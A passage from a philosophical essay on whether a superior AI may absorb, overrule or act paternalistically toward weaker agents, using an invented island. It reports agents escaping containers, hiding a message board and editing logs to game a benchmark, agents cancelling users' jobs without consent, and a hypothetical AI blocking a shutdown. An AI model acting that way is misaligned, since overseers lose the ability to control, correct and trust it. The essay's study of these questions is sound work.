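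Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks this line of thought is a mistake. In *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, Suleyman (2026) states that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. The main scientific argument is that consciousness probably evolved to help living things stay alive, and that language models have no body to keep in balance and no drive to survive. Suleyman also objects to treating Claude's statements about its moral status as evidence. Anthropic trains Claude, its model, on a document that describes Claude's moral status as uncertain, and Claude then expresses the same uncertainty. Suleyman says this is evidence only of how Anthropic trained it.

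The point about training is a good one, but it applies equally to a model trained by its developer to deny having feelings. An AI's reports about its inner life are weak evidence either way. Suleyman concedes that the science of consciousness is unsettled, which is hard to reconcile with such confidence in the conclusion of the biological argument. The essay's other main claim is that a system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. That could be true, and it would be a reason not to train AIs to believe they have rights, but it has no bearing on whether they can suffer.

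Pope Leo XIV also opposes rights for AI, mainly because of their effect on human responsibility. Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address of 30 October, calls machines tools and not persons, since they have no body, experience, joy or pain. Leo warns that rights or legal personality for AI could leave people who are harmed confronting a faceless entity. On the island, the outsiders could annex the territory and then refer the islanders' complaints to the AI.

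This is a strong argument against making an AI legally answerable in place of its owners, but a much weaker one against protecting an AI from mistreatment. Many countries forbid cruelty to dogs without letting owners shift legal responsibility onto them, and a law could treat AIs the same way. Whether AIs need such a law depends on facts about consciousness that nobody has established. In the meantime, a small chance that the council's system has interests seems like a reason to avoid destroying it casually, though not to rank it alongside the islanders.

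### One shared agent or many

People might also want to keep AI systems separate if having their own agent serves them better. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where several users drew on a resource that could not satisfy them all. In some runs a single agent served every user, and in others each user had a separate agent that could communicate with the other agents.

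In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget overnight. In another, four programmers each wanted a fix merged before a release deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic. Success there meant seeing the urgent patient in time and rebooking whoever had to move. The table gives the results for one of the models, Claude Opus 5. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the clinic row shows the success rate.

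| Setting | One shared agent | Separate agents | Separate agents with a leader or better instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | Beat the shared agent in groups of 4 and 8 |
| Release deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 95.3% |

In a fourth setting, groups ordered food or booked trips together, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The shared agent honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

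With the computing budget, many of the separate agents did nothing. Among agents running Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in groups of four to 10% in groups of sixteen. In the food and travel setting, the special request was nearly always sent to the agent responsible for the order, but that agent often placed the order before the message reached its context. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, 73% succeeded, compared with 45.5% when they reran them unchanged.

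Some agents also took over from others without asking. In the computing-budget scenario, agents running the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. An AI judge decided what counted as consent, and the researchers did not check its decisions against human judgments. Within the same scenario, runs with such takeovers usually produced more total value than runs without them.

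Someone who cared only about total value could therefore cite these results in favour of absorption. But the shared agent in the experiment worked for every user, whereas the AI off the island's coast works for the outsiders. The users also had no stake in running their own affairs, which is most of what the islanders stand to lose. In three of the four settings, the separate agents caught up with or overtook the shared agent once they had a leader or clearer instructions, so the users could have had most of the benefit without giving up their own agents.

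Separate agents can cause trouble even when they share a goal. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared single Claude agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both.

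With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the sepsis detection rate was 59 percentage points lower for software built by the teams than for software built by single agents. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So how a model behaves alone is a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave.

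On the sepsis task, much of the trouble came from each coder sticking to its own part. Compared with single agents, the teams less often tested the finished software, less often noticed that it would miss sick patients, and less often tried to fix it when they did notice. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap in a statistical analysis, although the same explanation worked much less well for the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and put one coder in charge of safety, with the power to change any coder's files.

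Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they treat the single agent's choice as right, which is a judgement about how to trade lives against money. Even so, the sepsis result is a warning for anyone who wants AIs to respect one another's boundaries, because the coders left one another's work alone and patients would have died as a result. Giving one agent a limited, openly declared power to overrule the rest helped, and did not require merging the nine agents into one.

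### Who may stop an AI?

Humans want a similar power over every AI system, and an AI that respected other AIs could interfere with that power. Suppose the outsiders' AI has learned to protect weaker agents and counts other AIs among them. The council decides to shut down its administrative system, which has been making mistakes. If the stronger AI sees this as an attack on a weaker agent, it might step in to prevent the shutdown.

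AI systems have already cooperated against their operators' wishes. Suleyman describes an incident in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents, each supposedly sealed in its own container, set up a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages. They broke out onto the internet and edited their logs to hide what they had done. They did all this to score well on a benchmark. Suleyman asks us to imagine the same agents believing that humans were unfairly imprisoning them.

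The conflict comes from four claims, each of which has some appeal:

1. A powerful AI should respect the independence of weaker agents.
2. Some weaker agents are AI systems.
3. Respecting an agent's independence means protecting it from anyone who would stop or edit it against its aims.
4. Humans must be able to stop or edit any AI system.

Suleyman and Leo would avoid the conflict by denying that AIs are the kind of agent that deserves such respect. This is simple, but it would be a terrible mistake if some AIs turned out to be conscious. It seems better to give up claim 3. As in the option of leaving the island alone, the outsiders' AI could refrain from absorbing other AIs on its own initiative, but it would not protect them from the people responsible for them. This fits Critch's view that an AI must respect a boundary that includes people's ability to make decisions about correcting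 it.

Claim 4 also needs to specify which humans may stop the system. The outsiders are human too, and their order to shut down the council's system could be the first step in an annexation. Leo asks for effective, informed and responsible human control over decisions about life, liberty and the use of force, and a foreign power that switched off the island's hospitals would hardly meet that standard. The authority to stop the system should normally rest with the council or a legal body it accepts. An emergency, such as the system attacking other countries, might justify an exception.

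Even then, an AI that its principals can switch off at will is subject to domination in Pettit's sense. This is harmless if the AI has no interests, but if it has them, human control does it some harm, and no arrangement can give humans a dependable off switch while freeing the AI from their power. The council could reduce the harm by saving the system's weights at every shutdown, so that it could reverse a mistake. This would allow it to act quickly on weak evidence of danger, though saving the weights does little for a system that nobody ever restarts.

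## The argument that incorporation would put resources to better use

When the council switches off its administrative AI, the chips that ran it become free for other work. A powerful AI could see the whole island the same way, as land, metal, electricity and computing power that somebody is using badly. That would give it a reason to absorb the islanders even if they gained nothing.

1. Outcomes should be as good as possible.
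2. The AI knows better uses for the weaker agent's resources than the weaker agent does.
3. Taking the resources would cost little.
4. So the AI should take them.

A government that forces a farmer to sell a field for a railway relies on similar reasoning, although it pays the farmer and answers to voters. Premise 2 is plausible for an AI that outperforms humans at nearly everything. Premise 3 is true of the island in one sense, since the AI could take it without a fight, but this counts only the AI's own losses. If taking people's home against their will is bad in itself, the takeover is worse than those losses suggest.

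### How much the AI loses by holding back

Suppose the weaker agent holds a share s of all resources. For every unit of value the AI could get from some of those resources, the weaker agent gets e, which we can call its efficiency. If the AI absorbs everything, the total value is 1. If it leaves the weaker agent alone, the AI produces 1 − s and the weaker agent produces s × e, so:

Loss = 1 − (1 − s + se) = s(1 − e)

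Let e be 0.01, so the weaker agent wastes 99% of what its resources could achieve. The value of s depends on how much there is to divide. In *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) counts 20 billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could affect, containing about 10²² stars in total.

| What the weaker agent keeps | Its share of everything | Value lost when e = 0.01 |
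|---|---|---|
| One star system | 1 in 10²² | About 1 part in 10²² |
| The Milky Way | 1 in 20 billion | About 1 part in 20 billion |
| One billionth | 0.000000001 | 0.00000000099 |
| One tenth | 0.1 | 0.099 |
| One half | 0.5 | 0.495 |

The AI could let everyone now alive keep the entire solar system and lose far less than a billionth of the achievable value. If the islanders' descendants owned half of all the galaxies and wasted them, almost half the value would be lost. So the argument is mainly about future claims to places nobody has reached, and it gives the AI very little reason to take anyone's present home.

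This depends on the AI being able to reach the galaxies. If it is confined to Earth, and the islanders hold resources in proportion to their numbers, ten million people out of eight billion hold about 1/800 of the total. The loss is then about 0.0012, more than a million times the loss when their share is a billionth. The argument for taking people's present homes is therefore strongest while an AI is powerful enough to take them but cannot yet expand beyond Earth.

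The loss is also never quite zero, so an AI that accepts premise 1 without exception will take the island for any net gain. The small size of the loss protects the islanders only if the AI gives their refusal some weight. If it considered seizing a people's territory as bad as losing one millionth of all achievable value, it would leave alone anyone who held fewer than about 20,000 galaxies and take from anyone who held many more. Carlsmith notes this weakness in moral theories that forbid certain acts until the stakes pass some threshold, which they can easily do when whole galaxies are at stake.

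### Paperclips in someone else's yard

Carlsmith's own reply builds on the example of a law-abiding sect with yards full of paperclips, whom a liberal would leave alone. The sect's neighbours spend their evenings on hobbies too, and a utilitarian could find a better use for all of that time. One listens to noise music, one collects stamps, and one watches bad television while drunk.

Carlsmith uses "meddling preferences" to mean preferences about what other people do within a space that is properly theirs, such as a wish that the islanders would put their steel to better use. A wish that the council would stop torturing prisoners is not meddling, or at least not in the same way, because torture also violates a boundary.

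Carlsmith then imagines that the sect's members are cleverer, harder-working and better organised than everyone else, and that they make the rest of society richer and healthier. They never cheat or threaten anyone. Within a few decades they will be more powerful than all other groups combined, and we somehow know that they will go on respecting everyone's rights. Other people will have secure yards that are enormous by today's standards, but most of the resources of the future will become paperclips.

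Carlsmith concedes that turning nearly all reachable resources into paperclips would be "a catastrophic waste of potential", even with everyone's basic rights secure. The reply distinguishes two ways of preventing this waste. One is to kill or rob the people who like paperclips. The other is to compete with them for resources that nobody owns yet, as one country might race another to settle an uninhabited territory. Carlsmith thinks distant galaxies are not "ours" in any meaningful sense, so a person who values joy or love more than paperclips may try to get there first.

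An example in Carlsmith's notes helps to show why you may not rob people just because they waste what they have. You may kill five people who break into your house to kill you, if you have to, but you may not run over five people on the road, even if you are dying and that is the only way to reach the hospital in time. The islanders' steel might be extremely useful elsewhere, but like the people on the road, they haven't attacked anybody.

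Nearly every agent with strong views could make the same argument, because nearly all of them think that others waste their resources. If the argument justified absorption, the islanders could rightly absorb the outsiders as soon as the council owned the stronger AI. Carlsmith warns that the more differences in values we allow to justify violence, the more we are asking for either violence or a world in which everyone has the same values.

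Distinguishing homes from unclaimed resources wouldn't fully protect weaker agents, though. A superintelligent AI could claim every galaxy before the people of an island without rockets had left the ground. It could also freeze their island by surrounding the sun with solar panels, even though it would be taking only sunlight that nobody had claimed. A fair rule for dividing space would have to deal with both problems, and MacAskill doubts that any rule is safe on all reasonable moral views. If ownership goes to whoever arrives first, those most willing to grab will get nearly everything, while equal shares would give a great deal to people who have no use for it.

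Carlsmith raises taxation as another hard case, asking whether a government could tax rich paperclip-lovers to help the poor. A tax would also reduce the waste that the resource argument objects to. If the weaker agent holds half of everything and the AI taxes away half of that, the loss falls from 0.495 to about 0.25, and the weaker agent still makes its own decisions. Even someone who thinks the waste is intolerable would need a further reason to favor incorporation over a tax.

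### A narrow target

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the resource argument its best support in "No Easy Eutopia", an essay in *Better Futures*. They call a future near-best if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future we could feasibly reach, and mostly-great if it has at least half. They claim that even mostly-great futures are a narrow target, which people are unlikely to hit unless they aim at it.

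One reason is that a single flaw can spoil an otherwise excellent future. In the paper's simplest model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each scored between 0 and 1, which might include happiness, freedom and diversity. A future that scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 averages 0.78, but its value is only 0.02. With five factors drawn at random, the expected value is about 0.03.

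Another reason is that the best uses of resources may be far better than almost all others, much as a few cities are far larger than the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion very happy people, free to live as they like, with war and most suffering gone. If value also grows in proportion to resources, this utopia would fall far short of the best possible future, because even an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of what was possible.

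If they are right, the islanders' efficiency may be below 0.01. But a narrow target is hard for the AI to hit too. The formula holds only if the AI uses everything perfectly. If the AI's efficiency is a, the loss from leaving the weaker agent alone is s(a − e). If the islanders' efficiency is 0.01 and the AI's is 0.02, letting the islanders keep half of everything loses only 0.005. If the AI's efficiency is below 0.01, absorbing them makes the world worse.

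The formula also assumes that doubling the resources doubles the value they can produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider views on which value has a ceiling, and these can change the result completely. On some of them, a civilisation with half the galaxies could come very close to the ceiling, so letting the islanders waste the other half would lose almost no value. On others, which add up good things and bad things separately, one star system full of suffering among 10²² good ones is enough to stop the future from being mostly-great. An AI with the second kind of view would barely object to the paperclips, but it would want to search every agent's territory for suffering.

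"No Easy Eutopia" makes a claim about which futures are valuable, not about what anyone may do to bring them about. MacAskill states that the series it belongs to doesn't require consequentialism, the view that only outcomes make acts right or wrong, and he denies that we should always maximise the good by whatever means.

In a companion essay, "Convergence and Compromise", MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that seizing power is usually a mistake, even if the target is narrow and other people will probably miss it. A person with a billionth of the world's power could multiply it a hundredfold and still have only a ten-millionth. Such a person can do more good by helping civilisation to survive and choose well, at least if many humans, aliens and AIs would come to share the same values after enough reflection. They add in a footnote that the argument doesn't work for anyone who is already extremely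 powerful, as the AI would be. But if minds do converge in this way, the AI has less need to absorb the islanders, because many of them would come to agree with it anyway.

### Buying instead of taking

An AI that wants the islanders' resources could offer to buy them. *Moral Trade*, by the philosopher Toby Ord (2015), describes trades that are possible because the parties have different moral views. In one example, Victoria cares most about animals, and Paul cares about global poverty. Paul becomes a vegetarian, and in return Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Each makes a small sacrifice and believes the trade makes the world better.

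MacAskill and Moorhouse apply the idea to galaxies. Suppose most people want something like the common-sense utopia, while a smaller group wants as much happiness as the universe can hold. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second group everything else, and both would get nearly all they wanted. If the islanders had a claim to half the galaxies and freely accepted a deal like this, the AI's loss would fall from 0.495 to about one part in 20 billion.

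This works because the islanders in the example have modest wants. If they instead love paperclips, and value twice as many paperclips twice as much, they have no reason to give up their half for little in return. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect little gain from trade between two insatiable views like this, unless the same thing can satisfy both. For instance, the paperclip-lovers might accept paperclip-shaped computers that run happy minds.

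Trade also presupposes that the islanders own something. Ord explains that every trade starts from a default, meaning what would happen without a deal, and that each party must prefer the deal to the default. If the AI would take the galaxies anyway, it can offer the islanders as little as a box of paperclips in exchange. Worse, it could threaten to create something they find horrible unless they give in. So moral trade can't show that the AI should respect the islanders' property, only that an AI that does respect it might have to give up very little.

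Even then, the islanders would need to know that the AI would keep its word. Ord points out that under most forms of consequentialism, people should break a deal if nobody can enforce it and their reputation won't suffer. An AI that accepts premise 1 would have the same reason to break its deal once it had the galaxies. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that superintelligence could make contracts that nobody can break, which would solve the problem if the islanders had some way to check them. Trading also carries a risk for the AI, because people who expect payment for giving up a wasteful habit have a reason to take one up. Ord gives the example of someone who starts eating meat in the hope that others will pay him to stop.

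### The value of variety

The resource argument treats the islanders as an inferior version of something the AI could produce, but part of their value may be that they are different. MacAskill develops this thought in Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), which draws on joint work with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. Many theories of value imply that the best use of fixed resources is to fill the world with exact replicas of a few kinds of being, which *The Saturation View* calls the Monoculture Recommendation. Most people find this repellent, and "No Easy Eutopia" includes a universe of identical lives among the ways the future could lose almost all its value.

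In *The Saturation View*, MacAskill proposes instead that the value of a life depends partly on how many similar lives already exist. Each near-duplicate adds less than the one before, and the total approaches a limit. In an invented example, the AI's favourite kind of life is worth 1 the first time, and each further copy is worth half as much as the last. The eleventh copy is then worth about 0.001. An islander's life that is only 1% as good as the original, but unlike any other, is worth about ten times as much as that copy.

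If the AI values variety, the island could be worth more to it intact than as raw material, and merging several weaker AI systems into one could mean a similar loss. However, the AI could create variety of its own, perhaps much more effectively than history has. Valuing variety also gives it a reason to keep one society of each kind, but not every society, so if two islands were nearly alike, it could absorb one of them. It might also stop the surviving island from changing, since change could destroy what made it rare, and the islanders would then be unable to alter their own way of life. And the value of variety gives almost no protection to the half of the universe that is full of paperclips, because each warehouse of paperclips after the first few adds almost no variety.

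### If the AI could be wrong

An AI's doubts about morality aren't always enough reason for it to leave weaker agents alone. Suppose it is 90% confident in its own values and 10% in the islanders', and each side's values treat the other's use of resources as worthless. If value grows in proportion to resources, moving one unit of resources from the islanders to the AI has an expected gain of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 units of value. The AI should then take everything, even though there is a one in ten chance that doing so would destroy everything of value.

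The result changes if extra resources matter less the more one has. Suppose that, under each set of values, a share is worth the square root of its size. The AI then does best by giving the islanders 0.1² ÷ (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 1.2% of everything. That is roughly 240 million galaxies, so modest doubt about the right values would be more than enough to protect the island.

MacAskill and Moorhouse show that the choice between a cautious and an ambitious option can depend heavily on the method used to compare different moral views. Their cautious option has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction. Their ambitious option has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. The cautious option comes out far ahead on one method, slightly ahead on another and far behind on a third. They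 draw no firm conclusion, but they suspect that when all the options are better than extinction, more weight should usually go to the views on which value has no ceiling, which are also the views on which wasted galaxies matter most.

A better reason for an uncertain AI to hold back is that absorption may be irreversible. If the AI absorbs the islanders and then discovers that they were right, it may have nobody left to return the island to, whereas leaving them alone for a century and then discovering that they were wasting their resources would only lose it a century's use of a tiny share of all resources. MacAskill thinks we should act as though we have almost no idea what the best futures look like, and would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society can steer itself towards them.

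This reply fails if the AI knows which uses of resources are best and has good grounds for its certainty, because it can't then appeal to the chance that the islanders know better. But it could still buy what it wants, and if people have a right to waste what is theirs, they keep that right even when the AI knows they are wasting it. The value of variety might also protect them, unless the AI knows that variety has no value. To conclude that it should take the island, the AI would need to be certain of premise 1 as well as premise 2. Even then, the islanders might be unable to tell an AI with good grounds for its certainty from one that was certain and wrong.

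## Overriding a weaker agent for its own good

An AI that wanted nothing from the islanders might still take over their island because it could run their lives better than they do. This would be paternalism. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin defines this as interfering with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and only because the one interfering believes it will benefit them.

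Seizing the island's steel for use elsewhere isn't paternalism, because the AI would be doing it for somebody else's benefit. Secretly adding the medicine to the water supply is paternalism even if no islander objects, because Dworkin's definition requires only that they haven't consented. If the council bans the medicine and the AI smuggles it to islanders who asked for it, the AI overrides the council but not the people it treats. If the islanders vote against the medicine and the AI treats everyone anyway, it is paternalistic towards those who voted no, while those who voted yes get what they wanted.

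### Uninformed choices

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined someone about to step onto a damaged bridge. In Dworkin's version, the person speaks only Japanese, so bystanders can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knew about the damage. If he knew and still wanted to cross, even to kill himself, the soft paternalist would let him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding him even then.

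Joel Feinberg gave the best-known defence of the soft view in *Harm to Self* (1986). He compared a person's authority over their own life to a state's sovereignty over its territory, which even a small incursion violates. He also thought we should demand better evidence that a choice is voluntary when the harm is more serious and harder to undo. The AI would therefore have more reason to check that an islander understood his choice if he refused the medicine on his deathbed than if he refused it at 20, when he could still change his mind the next year.

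Soft paternalism would give the AI very limited powers over the island. Suppose a forged report convinces the council that the medicine causes blindness. The AI could expose the forgery, and perhaps delay an irreversible act, such as burning the only supply, until the councillors had read the evidence. If they still refused the medicine, the AI would have to accept their decision.

In *Against Autonomy*, the philosopher Sarah Conly objects that Feinberg treats many acts as involuntary when people do them willingly, just without thinking very clearly. Conly also doubts that anyone can give a neutral account of what it means to be informed. Many motorcyclists who ride without a helmet know the risk of injury but have never vividly imagined living with the effects. We could call them informed because they know the facts, or uninformed because they don't appreciate what those facts mean.

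This problem is much worse when the paternalist is a superintelligent AI, because it will always know something relevant that the islanders don't. If an informed choice required knowing everything the AI knows, no human would make one, and soft paternalism would permit everything that hard paternalism does. The AI would need a standard that people can meet, and it could hold the islanders to the one used for hospital patients. A patient who understands the diagnosis, the alternatives and the likely result of refusing surgery has made an informed choice, even though the surgeon knows far more.

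### Means and ends

Paternalists also disagree about whether to correct people's means or their ends. Dworkin's weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends. If drivers care more about safety than convenience, a weak paternalist may force them to wear seat belts. A strong paternalist would also overrule a motorcyclist who truly prefers the wind in their hair to being safer, because the strong paternalist thinks this preference is mistaken.

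Two islanders might turn down the medicine while fully understanding what it does. The first wants to live to 120 but is afraid of needles and keeps cancelling the appointment. The second thinks 60 years is a complete life and wants to make room for the next generation. Treating either of them by force would be hard paternalism. The AI could at least say it was giving the first islander what she wanted, but with the second it would be replacing the islander's values with its own.

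The same distinction applies to the council. If it wants the island to keep living by fishing but sets quotas that will wipe out the fish, the AI could correct the quotas without questioning that aim. An AI that replaced the fishing fleet with data centres because it considered fishing a poor use of a life would be overruling the aim.

### The case for force

Conly defends hard paternalism about means, and her argument is the best available for an AI that wants to override people for their own good. It starts with a person about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink. If he ignored a warning, almost anyone would grab his arm, and Conly thinks it would be cruel to stand back out of respect for his decision. She argues that many ordinary choices are similar, because people smoke, borrow too much and save too little through errors in thinking, and end up with results they didn't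 want.

If such errors came from ignorance alone, education should fix them, but people still take up smoking despite decades of warnings. When Conly wrote, about 20% of American adults smoked, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. Taxes and insurance discounts had helped, but not enough. So Conly would ban cigarettes, and would decide on other bans by weighing their benefits against their drawbacks, including the resentment of the people they restrict. She sees no other natural line between permissible and impermissible paternalism.

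An AI could apparently do the weighing better than any legislature. Conly says that governments can judge people's choices well partly because officials aren't facing the temptation themselves at that moment. An AI might never face it. It could also tailor its interference to each islander, stopping the smokers who wish they had never started and leaving the contented ones alone.

However, Conly wants an elected government, not experts, to make paternalistic laws. She argues that everyone has roughly the same weaknesses in reasoning, so these weaknesses can't justify giving one group power over others. This argument against autocracy doesn't obviously apply to the AI, which wouldn't share the islanders' weaknesses. Someone who accepted the rest of Conly's argument would need a different reason to keep the AI from ruling.

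Even so, the argument is not enough to justify incorporation. Conly defends particular restrictions, such as those on cigarettes and trans fats, and each has to do more good than harm. If the AI were justified in vaccinating every islander by force, it could do so in a week and then leave. To justify abolishing the council, it would have to show that the islanders decide nearly everything badly, and that taking every decision away from them would do more good than correcting a few.

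### Who knows best?

In an earlier article, *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill, one utilitarian and one based on the absolute value of free choice. The utilitarian argument is that an ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can. Society has to rely on general assumptions about what people need, so when it interferes in someone's private life, it will probably interfere wrongly. Dworkin points out that such an argument can establish only a presumption against interference.

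A superhuman adviser could overturn that presumption. If it had talked to an islander every day for ten years and had studied millions of similar lives, it might predict what would make him happy much better than he could, without needing to rely on general assumptions. So anyone who opposes paternalism only because outsiders tend to get things wrong should expect to stop opposing it as AI improves.

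But a better adviser also makes force less useful, because people can take its advice. Suppose islanders choosing alone pick the treatment that best serves their own aims 70% of the time, and the AI would pick it 95% of the time. If they follow the AI's advice in 80% of cases and choose as well as before in the rest, they will pick the best treatment 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90% of the time. Advice alone would then achieve 20 of the 25 percentage points that the AI could gain by deciding for them. The remaining five points matter, because they might include many deaths, but they are a much weaker reason for ruling people than the full 25.

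The result also depends on what we count as good for the islanders. If only health, income and long life count, an AI could in principle measure whether its rule had made them better off. Dworkin notes that a person's good may also include making their own decisions and having others respect them as an independent agent. Mill thought a person's way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", whatever its other merits. If either view is even partly right, the AI would destroy some of the islanders' good while promoting the rest.

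Conly replies that Mill was too optimistic about what people do when nobody interferes. She says they copy their neighbours and often persist in habits that make them miserable. She may well be right, but a person who conforms out of habit can still have a life of their own and change it later.

### The insult

Another objection to paternalism, made by the philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong, is that it can wrong people even when the paternalist is entirely right about what is good for them. Shiffrin argues that paternalists substitute their own judgement or agency for another person's in a matter that is legitimately that person's to control, because they regard their own as superior. Quong argues that paternalism involves a negative judgement about someone's ability to make good decisions for themselves, and so treats an adult as we would treat a child.

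Conly answers that estimating people's abilities accurately is not disrespectful, and that helping them reach their goals shows that we value their lives. *Against Paternalism*, an essay on Libertarianism.org, replies that respecting people means taking their rights and autonomy seriously as well as caring about their welfare.

Shiffrin's version of the objection applies to an AI of any ability. The AI's superiority does make Conly's answer more tempting, since nobody need feel ashamed of reasoning worse than a superintelligence, and a chess program doesn't insult you by suggesting a better move than the one you had in mind. But if the program moved your pieces for you during a game, you could fairly complain that it was your game, and the complaint would be just as good if every move were excellent.

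Quong's version is a little harder to apply because it concerns how free and equal citizens treat one another, and the AI isn't a fellow citizen. But the outsiders who direct it are people. If they let the AI ban cigarettes on the island while they kept smoking at home, they would clearly be treating the islanders as inferiors. The insult would be less obvious if the outsiders lived under the same rules.

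Overriding someone for their own good can still be right. The man with the antifreeze would probably thank whoever grabbed his arm, and the insult to him matters far less than his life. Followers of Kant often hold that nobody may use force or lies to overrule a rational adult, however bad the adult's choice. On a less absolute view, the insult matters more the longer the interference lasts and the more choices it covers. Grabbing someone's arm takes a second and concerns one drink, whereas annexing the island would overrule ten million people on almost everything for as long as it lasted.

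### Nudging

An AI might avoid force by changing how it presents the choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein call this a nudge, which predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their financial incentives. For example, more workers save for retirement when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them opt out. The AI could persuade the council to book an appointment for every islander, and anyone who didn't want the medicine could cancel.

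Nudging the islanders seems fairly harmless if they know about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a study of end-of-life care in which a default worked just as well when people were told that somebody had chosen it because defaults are usually effective. An AI could therefore be open about many of its nudges without making them much less effective. The encyclopedia also suggests that a secret nudge limits a person's autonomy if they would reject its influence once they learned about it, and it would then stop working.

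Conly thinks nudging combines the faults of both approaches, because it manipulates people and still lets them choose badly. The manipulation becomes more serious when the nudger is superhuman. A cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level makes people a bit more likely to eat it. If an AI could find the wording that would lead 99% of islanders to accept the medicine, they could still refuse, but their ability to refuse would no longer have much effect on the outcome.

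The outsiders would also be poor judges of whether their AI had gone too far. Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum found that Americans on the left tended to support nudges when the example served a liberal cause and oppose the same nudges when it served a conservative one, while people on the right did the reverse. The outsiders would likewise presumably see little wrong with nudging the islanders towards the outsiders' own values.

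### Mill's barbarians

In the introduction to *On Liberty*, Mill excluded children from his defense of liberty, along with whole peoples he considered too backward to improve through free and equal discussion. "Despotism is a legitimate mode of government in dealing with barbarians", he wrote, provided the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. Until a people could improve through discussion, he thought, the most they could hope for was a ruler like Akbar or Charlemagne. Mill had an interest in the matter, since he had worked for more than thirty years for the East India Company, which ruled much of India.

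The passage is a warning about guardians because Mill's conditions do little to restrain them. The despot decides which peoples are ready for liberty, what counts as improvement and whether any has taken place. If his subjects object, he can take the objection as a sign that they aren't ready. This reasoning is bad even when the ruler is kind. Mill cared deeply about liberty, yet he assumed that the empire employing him met his conditions.

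An AI could apply Mill's exception to everyone, because no discussion between humans and a superintelligence would be equal. It might think of the most learned islander roughly as Mill thought of barbarians. If a people loses its claim to liberty by being far less capable than its ruler, humanity would lose its claim as soon as someone built a clever enough machine, even though no human had become less capable. More plausibly, the claim depends on what people can do in absolute terms, such as understanding their situation, forming plans and giving reasons to one another. The islanders can still do all of these after the AI arrives.

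### What people would want if they knew more

Some guardians might hope to avoid imposing their own values by acting on what the weaker agents would want if they were wiser. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, proposed that an AI do this for all of humanity. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up closer together and were more like the people they wished to be. It would act where these improved wishes agreed and leave matters alone where they conflicted.

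In the simplest case, a person wants a diamond and asks for box A, but you know the diamond is in box B. If you hand over box B, they get what they would have asked for had they known where the diamond was. This is ordinary soft paternalism about means. The other steps go much further. Making someone more like the person they wish to be could change their ends, and a devout islander might become an atheist in the process.

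Yudkowsky worried about this and built several protections into the idea. He wanted humanity to remain in charge of its own destiny. He thought the AI should need much more agreement to do something people can't understand than to stop something they would predictably regret. If people's improved wishes opposed the whole arrangement, the AI should replace itself with something else they wanted or shut down in an orderly way. The extrapolated islanders might well ask the AI to offer its medicine, answer questions and otherwise keep out of their affairs.

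The outcome depends on whose volition the AI extrapolates. Yudkowsky had all of humanity in mind, and the islanders are a tiny part of it. If the AI extrapolated everyone's volition together, the rest of the world's wishes could decide what happened to the island. To respect the islanders, the AI would have to extrapolate their volition separately, and it might then find that the majority and the 200,000 who want to leave never come to agree.

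Even if the AI correctly concludes that every islander would welcome annexation with enough knowledge, they have not agreed to it. Your neighbour may be able to prove that you would sell your house if you knew what he knows about the ground beneath it, but that doesn't entitle him to move in and leave the money on your doorstep. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all.

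Hypothetical consent matters when nobody can give an actual answer. Surgeons operate on unconscious patients because nearly all of them would agree. Gerald Dworkin describes a contractualist view that allows somewhat more, on which interference is justified if everyone would agree to it given suitable knowledge and motives. For instance, since people know they can become depressed, they might all agree to short interventions to prevent suicide, which would allow time to find out whether depression was the cause. This is a good argument for brief, reversible interventions, but it is much less convincing for a permanent government, which people can refuse in advance and have reason to fear.

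The islanders would also have no way to check the AI's extrapolation. If they protested that they would never agree to annexation, the AI could reply that they would if they knew more, and it could give the same reply to every further protest. If the AI believed this, it could test it by teaching them. If they then accepted, it would have their actual consent. If they couldn't understand the reasons, or understood them and still refused, the AI should abide by their refusal and treat its extrapolation only as evidence about what might benefit them.

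### The dispute of November 2026

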